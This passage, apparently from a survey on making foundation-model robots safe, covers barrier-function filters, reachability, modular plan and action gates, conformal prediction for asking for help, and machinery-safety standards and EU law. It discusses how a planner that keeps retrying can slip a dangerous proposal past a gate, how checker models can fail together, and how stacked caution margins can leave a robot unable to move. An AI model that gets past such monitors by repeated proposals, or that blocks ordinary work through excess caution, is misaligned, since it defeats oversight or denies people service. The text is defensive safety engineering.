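If there is a bed behind the robot, the bottom right entry leaves no permitted speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore requires a filter to have not only correct optimisation but also fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation has no solution.

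**Braking makes the calculation harder.** The example assumes the robot can change speed instantly, but motors and brakes change it gradually. Once the filter starts to act, the speed limit 2h falls at 2v, or 2.4 m/s² when the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s. The ward robot's brakes are guaranteed to slow it by only 1 m/s². If the robot started braking 1.1 m from the person, it would need 0.72 m to stop and would end up 0.38 m away, inside the minimum distance.

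Formally, the trouble is that the robot's command is now an acceleration, which affects the distance only through the speed, so dh/dt doesn't depend on the command at all. Ames and colleagues describe barrier functions for such cases that put conditions on higher derivatives of h. For the ward robot it is simpler to include the braking distance in h:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

where b is the guaranteed braking of 1 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues derive a safe set of the same form for a car approaching a wall. At 1.0 m and 1.2 m/s, h is 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, so the robot is already outside the safe set although it is still a metre from the person. It has to start braking at 1.22 m.

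Delay adds to this distance. A warehouse robot in Or's review, also driving at 1.2 m/s, covers 0.3 m in the quarter of a second before its brakes engage. Collisions with approaching people are even harder to prevent, since people can walk into a robot that has already stopped. Designers then have to either assume a top speed for people and leave the robot room to back away, or guarantee only that the robot will be stationary when a person touches it.

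### Computing the safe set

For an arm with many joints, finding a suitable h by hand is difficult. Reachability analysis computes the safe set instead. A designer specifies the failures, for example all states in which the robot is touching a person, and the method works backwards to find every state from which the robot cannot avoid failure, as *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains. The calculation can assume the worst disturbance within stated limits, such as the most unhelpful step a person could take. Outside this set of unsafe states, the filter leaves the model's actions alone. At the edge, it replaces them with the best escape action, which comes from the same calculation. The drawback is that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017)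 notes. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a pursuit problem with four quantities in 16 milliseconds on one graphics card, using 31 values for each quantity, or about 900,000 combinations. Four quantities could describe how the ward robot drives: two position coordinates, its heading and its speed. An arm with seven joints needs fourteen quantities, and the same grid would have about 8 × 10²⁰ combinations.

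Engineers can avoid most of this work by checking one escape plan at a time. The filters reviewed in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulate the robot following the model for a moment longer and then switching to a backup manoeuvre such as braking. If the simulated robot stays safe, the model keeps control. These filters can intervene unnecessarily because they test whether the backup would work, not whether the model's own plan is safe. For example, a filter might stop a robot that was about to turn away from a wall anyway. One of the filters, gatekeeper, reduces this problem by searching for the latest safe moment to switch.

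In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a large controller condenses the images and instruction into a short list of numbers, and a small learned network turns that list and a few safety signals into the final action. Existing verification tools can handle the small network, so nobody has to verify the large one.

### A filter behind a pretrained policy

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added a safety layer called ATACOM to Octo, a pretrained robot policy they had fine-tuned to play air hockey. The robot had to hit a puck into the goal while keeping the end of its arm on the table surface, the rest of the arm clear of the table and its joints within their limits. Octo output a velocity across the table, which inverse kinematics converted into joint velocities. ATACOM adjusted these before they reached the controller. It builds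 a surface from the configurations that satisfy the constraints and maps each proposed motion to one that stays on that surface.

The team tested versions of Octo from different stages of fine-tuning on a physical robot. With ATACOM, the robot respected the constraints throughout, and its success rate rose steadily with training. Without it, the robot heavily violated the constraints and succeeded less often. The violations grew with more training, even though the demonstrations were safe.

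The result is evidence against the idea that a robot will become safe by imitating safe behaviour. It is less relevant to SafeVLA and similar methods, which penalise harm during training, because Octo was not trained this way. The result also shows that a filter does not have to make a robot worse at its task.

But air hockey is an easy case for a filter, because the table is flat and never moves, and the policy in the experiment received the puck's position and velocity as numbers. ATACOM needs the system's state and equations of motion that are linear in the action, ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a. It also needs every safety condition as a smooth function. Tölle and colleagues argue that most robot arms meet the first requirement and that practitioners know enough to meet the second, but they concede that writing down all the constraints for a scene can be demanding. It is easy to write "keep the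 cup upright" as a limit on an angle, but "don't give disinfectant to a patient" can't be written as a function of the arm's joint angles.

### Checking plans as well as motions

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to cover both kinds of rule in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They distinguish action safety, which concerns collisions, forces and joint limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate given what things are. They also add human-centred safety, which requires that people find the robot predictable and can trust it.

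They argue that no single mechanism provides all of this. Safety training improves a model's typical behaviour, but when the model meets a hazard it has not learned to handle, nothing stops its mistake from reaching the motors. A physical filter can stop some of these mistakes, but it cannot detect semantic hazards. A language model that reviews plans might detect them, but it can hallucinate, and it can't prevent a collision once the arm is moving. Methods that learn people's preferences don't enforce hard limits.

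They therefore propose a system with several parts:

- A monitoring layer assesses the risk in what the robot perceives, plans and commands. It can use extra sensors, a second foundation model as a critic, and calculations of collision margins.
- A decision gate blocks unsuitable plans, and either sends the planner back to try again or asks the user what they meant.
- An action gate corrects the motor commands, typically with a safety filter.

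Every plan and command must pass through the gates. The gates should share no parameters or training objectives with the model they check, and as little training data as possible. On the ward, the decision gate would have to stop a delivery of disinfectant to bed 4, and the action gate would have to slow the robot when a patient steps out from behind a curtain.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the design with a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child moves towards its path. The monitoring layer sets a keep-out zone that moves with the child. Its radius is 1.0 m because of the heat, although 0.3 m would be enough to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, so the robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects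 near children would instead reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper.

The monitoring layer has changed the barrier function h from d − 0.3 to d − 1.0. If the child were standing 1.3 m away and α were 2 per second, the speed limit would drop from 2.0 to 0.6 m/s. This elegantly connects knowledge about hot pans to a filter that only handles distances. But the proof covers only whether the robot keeps the distance it has been given. The monitoring layer still depends on a learned model to detect that the pan is hot and to choose the right distance.

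So the argument does not fully support the word "necessary" in the title. Each mechanism leaves a gap, which is a good reason to use several, but gaps may remain when they are combined. If the decision gate mistakes disinfectant for water, the action gate will still let the robot deliver it at a safe speed. The pan example is also a thought experiment, not a test of the design. An independent layer can offer a guarantee against collisions and excessive speed or force if its assumptions hold with real cameras and real people, but for semantic hazards it offers only a second check, without a guarantee.

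### When the checks fail together

The value of a second model as a check depends on how much it differs from the first. Kim and colleagues concede that a gate built on a foundation model may share the faults of the model it checks, because models from different companies can have training data and design choices in common. Suppose the ward robot makes 100 mistakes a day and the checker misses 1% of them. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the mistakes, about one mistake a day gets through. If a misleading label on a bottle causes both models to err, the checker could miss every mistake of that kind. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how closely the two models' errors are related.

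Letting a planner retry after a rejection creates another weakness. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous proposals it tests. If a planner submits ten dangerous proposals in a row and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After fifty, it is 92%. This can happen without any attempt to evade the gate, since such systems normally retry after a rejection. The remedy is to define the whole set of permitted actions before considering any proposal, as a barrier function does with speeds, but it is far from clear how a decision gate could do this for plans expressed in words.

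Too much caution is also a risk. Kim and colleagues warn that when each module applies its own strictest standard, the margins add up until the robot can't move. Suppose the ward robot is 0.6 m wide and has to pass someone in a corridor. If the perception module allows 0.2 m for error, the decision gate adds 0.3 m for comfort and the action gate adds its 0.5 m minimum, the robot needs 1.6 m of free floor beside the person. A parked bed may leave less than that, and the robot would then block the corridor.

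They propose to fix this by having the modules coordinate, so that the decision gate rejects a plan only when the action gate reports that it cannot keep the required distance. Coordination takes time if the decision gate runs on a large model, so they suggest that the action gate make the robot move more cautiously until the decision gate has finished.

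## The case for measured risk and calibrated uncertainty

A barrier function can keep the ward robot half a metre from a patient, but it can't verify that the cup contains water. Majumdar's group at Princeton works on gaps like this. Their strongest argument for measuring error rates and having robots ask for help is that no proof will ever cover every situation a robot could meet in an open world.

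A proof that a robot is safe needs assumptions about its surroundings, and nobody can list everything that might turn up on a hospital ward. Engineers could instead test the robot on, say, 1,000 of the ward's requests picked at random, which may reveal errors with causes that nobody would have thought to list. Drug regulators already rely on trials because chemistry alone can't prove that a drug is safe. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that trials monitored by the US Food and Drug Administration must control their error rates explicitly.

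The approach also treats the model as a black box. In the talk *Robots That Know When They Don't Know*, Majumdar describes methods that scale with the growing abilities of foundation models. When a better model comes out, engineers have to repeat the measurement but need no new theory.

### One request or all of them

Firoozi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in robots. Instance-level uncertainty concerns a single input, such as one bottle that could hold water or disinfectant, and determines whether the robot should act or ask. Distribution-level uncertainty concerns the error rate over all the inputs the robot will receive, such as the share of a year's deliveries in which it brings the wrong item. The hospital needs that rate to decide whether to use the robot.

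A model's error rate doesn't show how well it can identify its doubtful cases. Suppose a hospital robot's model picks the right bottle 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated and the hospital knows its error rate, but the hospital can't tell from its output which deliveries the robot should ask about. Another model might identify its doubtful cases perfectly but have so many that nurses would rather fetch the bottles themselves.

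### Why the number has to match real accidents

A frequentist takes a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 to mean that about one in 10,000 such trips ends in a collision. A Bayesian takes it as a degree of belief, which starts from a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) and changes as data come in. Firoozi and colleagues argue that safety usually needs the frequentist reading. If a company states a limit on its car's probability of crashing, the actual crash rate should stay within that limit.

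Bayesian estimates don't have to satisfy this, because they depend on the prior. Suppose the ward robot makes 100 test deliveries without hitting anyone. An analyst who starts by treating every collision rate as equally likely estimates the rate at 1 in 102. A colleague with strong faith in the design adds the equivalent of 9,998 safe deliveries to that prior and gets 1 in 10,100. At 500 deliveries a day, the first estimate implies about five collisions a day and the second about one every 20 days. Both analysts applied Bayesian inference correctly, but at most one of their estimates can be right.

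*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes a failure that engineers call probability dilution. Satellite operators use tracking data to compute the probability that two objects will collide. Past a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed probability, because it is spread over a wider range of possible positions and less of it falls on those where the objects collide.

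In the simplest case, where the tracking error is the same in every direction, the computed probability that two satellites will collide can't exceed 1 − e^(−R²/(2S²)), where R is their combined radius and S is the standard deviation of the error. A NASA group treated any probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Once S is more than about 34 times R, the computed probability stays below that level even if the satellites are going to collide. For the same reason, a ward robot with a badly smeared lens could compute a lower chance of hitting somebody than one with a clean lens.

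### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. This method needs a trained model and n calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that were not used in training. For the ward robot, a case could be a request, an image of the trolley and the item the nurse wanted. Let f(x)_y be the probability that the model assigns to option y in case x, and let ε be the error rate the hospital will accept.

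1. For each calibration case, compute the score s_i = 1 − f(x_i)_(y_i), where y_i is the right answer. The score is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. In a new case, put every option y with 1 − f(x)_y ≤ q into the set.

The set contains the right answer exactly when the new case's own score, s_new, is at most q. The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the n + 1 cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, leaving ties aside. It is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

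P(right answer in the set) = P(s_new ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

Exchangeability holds if the hospital draws its calibration cases at random from the same stream of requests the robot will serve, but can fail as soon as that stream changes.

The proof holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that random scores also give valid sets, but these sets are useless because they contain a random selection of options, large enough to include the right one at the required rate.

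With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, every option with a probability of 0.2 or more enters the set. For example, a nurse asks for "the bottle" when there are four on the trolley, and the model gives water 0.55, saline 0.30, juice 0.10 and disinfectant 0.05. Water and saline both enter the set, so the robot asks which one the nurse wants. If a clearer request changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, only water enters the set, and the robot fetches it.

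### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over all requests, so the failures can cluster in one type of request. If 90% of requests are for food and drink and 10% are for medicine, the sets could contain the right answer every time for food and drink and never for medicine. Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar example with two groups of people, and note that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input without further assumptions. The hospital could calibrate separately on medicines, but it would need enough medicine cases.

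The 90% guarantee covers all requests together, including those where the robot asks for help, so the robot may be right less than 90% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks for help on 80% of requests and acts alone on the other 20%. If all the failures occurred when it acted alone, it could be wrong on half of those requests and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer, varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target error rate, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which leaves a 6% chance that it is below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000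 cases, which usually brings coverage to between 88% and 92%.

Some Bayesians see this averaging as the main flaw in frequentist guarantees. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that it covers many datasets that nobody has observed and ignores the one in hand. Their alternative gives a range of likely error rates for the actual data, and it allows for the worst possible prior instead of choosing one. For simple right-or-wrong errors, both methods lead to the same Beta distribution, so they differ less in this case than the objection suggests. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds that the Bayesian version also assumes that deployment data match the calibration data.

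Engineers can also combine the two approaches by using a Bayesian model to compute the scores. A poor prior then makes the sets larger than necessary, but they still contain the right answer at the chosen rate.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the robot confidently chooses the metal bowl, it could start a fire.

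KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in most tests) writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters serve as f(x)_y. Ren and colleagues did not use the probability of a whole written step because it depends heavily on the step's length. If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who picks an option or halts the robot.

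The team used 400 calibration cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. To allow for an unlucky sample, they calibrated for a lower error rate than they would accept, so that they could be 99% sure of staying within the acceptable rate. With 400 cases and an acceptable error rate of 15%, that means calibrating for about 11%.

The steps of a task are not exchangeable, because each action affects what the robot observes next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. With a 75% target, this guarantees that the sets contain the right choice at every step in at least 75% of tasks.

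In simulation, the team ran 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, and KnowNo stayed closer to its 85% target overall than the alternatives. They also tested it on a real robot arm, which sorted toy food according to preferences the model had only partial information about, and on a mobile robot, which handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler rule, tuned to produce equally good plans, that adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total.

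| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food sorting, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help clearly worked, but the robot asked often. At the rate seen in the kitchen tests, the ward robot would ask 335 questions a day over its 500 deliveries. It should ask fewer in a real ward, since the team made many of the test instructions ambiguous on purpose.

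The kitchen robot's plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed just 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the plan. It assumes that the text describing the scene is correct, that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses and that the person answers correctly.

A test with other language models best supports the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E. Its plans still met the target, with 87% correct, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases, against 67% with PaLM 2. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often and the error rate stays the same. By the same logic, today's much stronger models should ask less often.

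### From plans to perception and movement

A robot can also offer the wrong options when it asks a question. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks for a soda and is offered Coke, Sprite or an apple. KnowNo would count this as a success if the set included the soda the person wanted. In Liang and colleagues' method, the model looks up similar past requests, with explanations of which options were valid, before it rates the options for the new request. This reduced needless questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. They also measure how often a set includes an unsafe option, which matters on a ward because a tired nurse might pick it.

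*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) separates uncertainty about what the camera shows from uncertainty about what to do. The two need different remedies. If the ward robot can't read a label, it should look again from another angle, since asking the nurse to rephrase the request wouldn't help.

Researchers tested the idea on driving. Conformal prediction converts the vision model's confidence into a perception score, and the vehicle takes another image when the score is below 0.7. A second score, the decision score, estimates whether the plan obeys ten written rules, such as always waiting for pedestrians. To calibrate it, the team used software that translates plans into a formal model and checks them against the rules. In 50 test scenes, four plans broke a rule, and all four had a decision score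 below 0.7. Rejecting plans that scored below 0.7 reduced violations from 8% to zero.

This is promising, but 50 scenes is a small sample. Even if the vehicle had carried out the other 46 plans without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). The scores are also weaker than a conformal guarantee, which requires fixing the error target before seeing the new case, but Bhatt and colleagues work backwards from each case to the target at which only one answer remains. Most of the improvement in the plans came from fine-tuning the model, which raised the share that obeyed the rules from 32% to 93%. Removing images with high perception uncertainty before fine-tuning raised it to 96%.

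*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its method samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a world model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and chooses among them, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot performs it, and if it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a human correction and later learns from it.

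On a task with a real arm and a cup, people corrected the robot during 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when people stepped in as they saw fit and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The guarantee now takes physical ability into account, but it holds only if the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases with a target of 85%, far below what a hospital would want.

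*CPNav* (2026) also applies conformal prediction, in this case to the directions a robot takes while searching for an object. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to mark out a region that on average contains at least a chosen share of future unsafe states. This guarantee is closer to what the ward needs than a limit on all errors, most of which are harmless.

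### The price of a strict target

The targets in these experiments allow errors in 15% or 25% of cases. Stricter ones need more calibration data, and the minimum follows directly from the method. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k can't be larger than n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the prediction set includes every option and the robot has to ask for help every time.

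Labelling 9,999 cases would take about 100 hours at the speed Ren and colleagues labelled their longer tasks, and a robot company could easily manage that. But at 500 deliveries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means a wrong set every 20 days. To reduce that to one a year, the hospital would need 182,499 cases, about a year's worth of deliveries, and labelling them would take about a year of full-time work.

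These are minimums. With 9,999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 10,000. The hospital would need about 46,000 cases to be 99% sure that it isn't, which is the confidence level Ren and colleagues wanted. It could apply the strict target only to dangerous items, but every calibration case would then have to involve a dangerous item, and those are rarer.

The labels would also have to be almost perfect. With 9,999 cases, the threshold is the single highest score, so one mistake can determine it. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, about ten labels are wrong, and a good model will give those labels a probability close to zero. The threshold is then so loose that the set includes nearly every option, and the robot asks about almost everything.

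## The case for keeping learned models out of safety functions

Machinery-safety engineers have long had a rule that a learned model may move a robot but must not be relied on to prevent injuries. A robot that asks a nurse which bottle she wants can wait for her answer, but if its arm is already swinging towards her head, something has to stop it at once.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The ward robot would have several: a protective stop that halts it when a scanner detects someone too close, limits on its speed and the force of its arm, and a red button that stops everything. The VLA that picks up cups performs no safety function, although its mistakes are a major reason the robot needs such functions.

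Keeping learned models out of safety functions is a stricter rule than requiring an independent safety layer, which can include a second foundation model that reviews plans. Safety engineers can accept such a reviewer as long as nobody relies on it. In the strongest version of their view, a learned model may always make the robot more cautious, for instance by requesting a stop when it detects a child behind the trolley, but it may never cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. The safety argument then has to hold whatever the model outputs, as it does with an independent safety layer.

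### Calculating how often a stop fails

A relay that cuts power to a robot's motors can fail by opening by itself, which is only a nuisance because the robot stops unnecessarily. Its contacts can also weld together, so the robot keeps moving when it should stop. Engineers call this a dangerous failure. Manufacturers run many relays until they wear out to find the average time to dangerous failure.

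Suppose the set of parts behind the ward robot's protective stop (scanner, logic and relay) fails dangerously once every 30 years on average, which is 1/(30 × 8,760), or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, per hour. Engineers can add a second, separate set that can stop the robot on its own, and have the robot test both sets every day. The stop then fails only if both sets fail on the same day, which has a chance of (24 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶)² per day, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

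Some causes, such as overheating, disable both sets at once. If these causes account for 5% of failures, they add 0.05 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. This is over 500 times the rate of coincidental failures, so the total is also about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Machine builders grade such results on two scales. ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines performance levels, and IEC 61508 and its machinery version, IEC 62061, define safety integrity levels.

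| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching safety integrity level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The failure rate of the ward robot's stop is in the range for performance level b with the first set of parts and level d with the second. The level also depends on the circuit's structure, which engineers sort into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports that the previous industrial robot standard required performance level d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general.

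### Why a large network has no such number

A network fails when its output for an image is wrong, not when its parameters wear out, and parts catalogues don't list how often that happens. Adding a second copy doesn't help, because both copies produce the same wrong output for the same image. All of the failures then have a common cause, instead of 5% of them.

Engineers can still measure a network's error rate, but the required rate is very low. Suppose people step into the ward robot's path 20 times an hour and a learned person detector misses one in 10,000 of them. The detector would fail dangerously 0.002 times an hour, or about once every three weeks, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for level d. To meet that limit, it would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million.

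Like learned models, conventional safety software doesn't wear out, and nobody calculates its failure rate from parts. The standards instead regulate how engineers write it, requiring a written specification, a simple structure, reviews and thorough tests. A condition such as "brake if anything is closer than 1.22 m" takes a few lines of code, and a reviewer can go through every case. Nobody can write a comparable specification of which arrangements of pixels show a person.

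The stronger objection to large networks seems to be that engineers have nothing to check them against. The objection is weaker for a small network with a few numerical inputs, which existing verification tools can handle.

### What performance level d means for accidents

A robot that runs around the clock operates for 8,760 hours a year. At level d, its protective stop would fail dangerously once every 114 to 1,142 years on average. A fleet of a thousand such robots would have between one and nine dangerous failures a year.

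These are failures of the stop function. Such a failure injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before a test reveals the fault, and the model drives the robot at them instead of steering around them. The injury rate could therefore be much lower than the failure rate.

It could also be much higher, because the number leaves out every accident in which all the parts work as designed. Suppose the ward robot's scanner covers a flat plane 20 cm above the floor, so it detects legs but not the head of a patient leaning out of bed. If 1% of the 20 encounters an hour are like this, the robot has 0.2 encounters an hour in which its level-d stop offers no protection. The learned detector, which no engineer would certify, misses only 0.002 encounters an hour.

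A strict ban on learned models would therefore make this robot more dangerous. The version that lets a model add stops avoids this because the robot can use both devices. If their misses were independent, only 0.00002 encounters an hour would get past both. The detector would add a lot of protection for the hospital, even though the certificate would cover only the scanner.

### Which standard covers which robot

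The rules that apply to a robot depend on its use, as Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out, so the same humanoid can fall under one standard in a factory and another in a shop. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision largely dropped the blanket requirement for performance level d. According to IBF Solutions, an annex to Part 2 now assigns a level to almost every conceivable safety function.

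ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as covering complete robot applications, from installation to disposal. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes to Part 1, including two classes of robot for functional safety, a test of the maximum force that robots in the lower class can exert, and cybersecurity requirements. But ISO (2025) excludes healthcare and service robots from Part 1, so Part 1 would not apply to the ward robot.

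ISO 13482 fits better because it covers service robots and the conditions under which they may touch people. ISO says the new edition excludes medical applications, so the standard probably covers fetching water but might not cover handing out medicine.

None of these standards properly covers a factory robot that balances on legs. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover such robots in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access, which would exclude a hospital ward. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, adds that existing standards also overlook untrained users, and a ward has many of them. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday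 Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

None of this bans learned safety functions. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Safety engineers who hold the strict view want only the second for a robot like ours. TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would add them, and BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a guide for developers who integrate AI into safety functions.

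China is writing its own standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the market regulator has approved six, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. These are voluntary, as the "GB/T" in their numbers indicates. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a much larger plan that includes safety governance. It also says that China wants to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, so many robots may be at work before most of the standards exist.

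| Text | Latest status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2025; recognised under the EU's old Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026 | IBF Solutions |
| ISO 13482, second edition | In final approval in September 2026, still unpublished | Le Fil Robotique |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | ISO/IEC |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Working draft, with a last status date of May 2024 | ISO/IEC |
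| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026; no publication date announced by September | ISO, Le Fil Robotique |
| Six Chinese humanoid standards | Approved by October 2026 | Gasgoo |
| China's plan for at least 100 standards by 2028 | Draft; comments closed on 23 September 2026 | Xinhua |

### European law on learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, permits learned safety functions but makes them harder to sell. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess whether safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" conform. The manufacturer of a conventional scanner that detects people can do the assessment alone if recognised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer applies them in full.

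When a learned safety function is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that function. A VLA that only moves the arm doesn't trigger the assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep learned models out of safety functions, even if they disagree with the safety engineers' argument for doing so.

It is unclear which networks count as self-evolving, because the term isn't among the 38 definitions in the EU Regulation's main article on terms. Many robot models keep the same weights after sale, so on a narrow reading they don't evolve. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* takes a broader reading, under which a model with fixed weights may still qualify if it was trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI assessment services, so it would benefit from the broader reading.

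Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors had yet to agree on the draft chapter about AI-supported safety functions when national and industry experts endorsed four other draft chapters on 5 November 2026. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

Several of the Regulation's requirements matter for foundation-model robots, including those whose models perform no safety function:

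- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- Losing the network connection must not create a hazard, which affects any robot that depends on a model in a distant data centre.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is awkward for a robot whose main attraction is that it follows almost any instruction.
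- Software-based safety systems in such machines must allow recording of data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep the data for a year.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* exempted machinery from most of them and told the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products take effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety standards, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) observes that the amendment's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements apply, for up to 18 months, learned safety functions will have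 to meet only the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, not the detailed ones for high-risk AI.

The July law also gave the AI Act a new definition of a safety component. It covers a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people. Taken literally, the second half includes the VLA, since a failure can swing the arm into a patient. The preamble supports a narrower reading, because it excludes AI meant solely for automation or convenience from safety functions. If the literal reading prevails, the distinction between moving the robot and protecting people could matter less legally.

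### A legged robot can't simply switch off

The rule works best for machines that are safe when they are off. The ward robot is one, because when its power is cut, its brakes engage and it stands still on its wheels. ISO's humanoid draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", so they can fall over when the power is cut.

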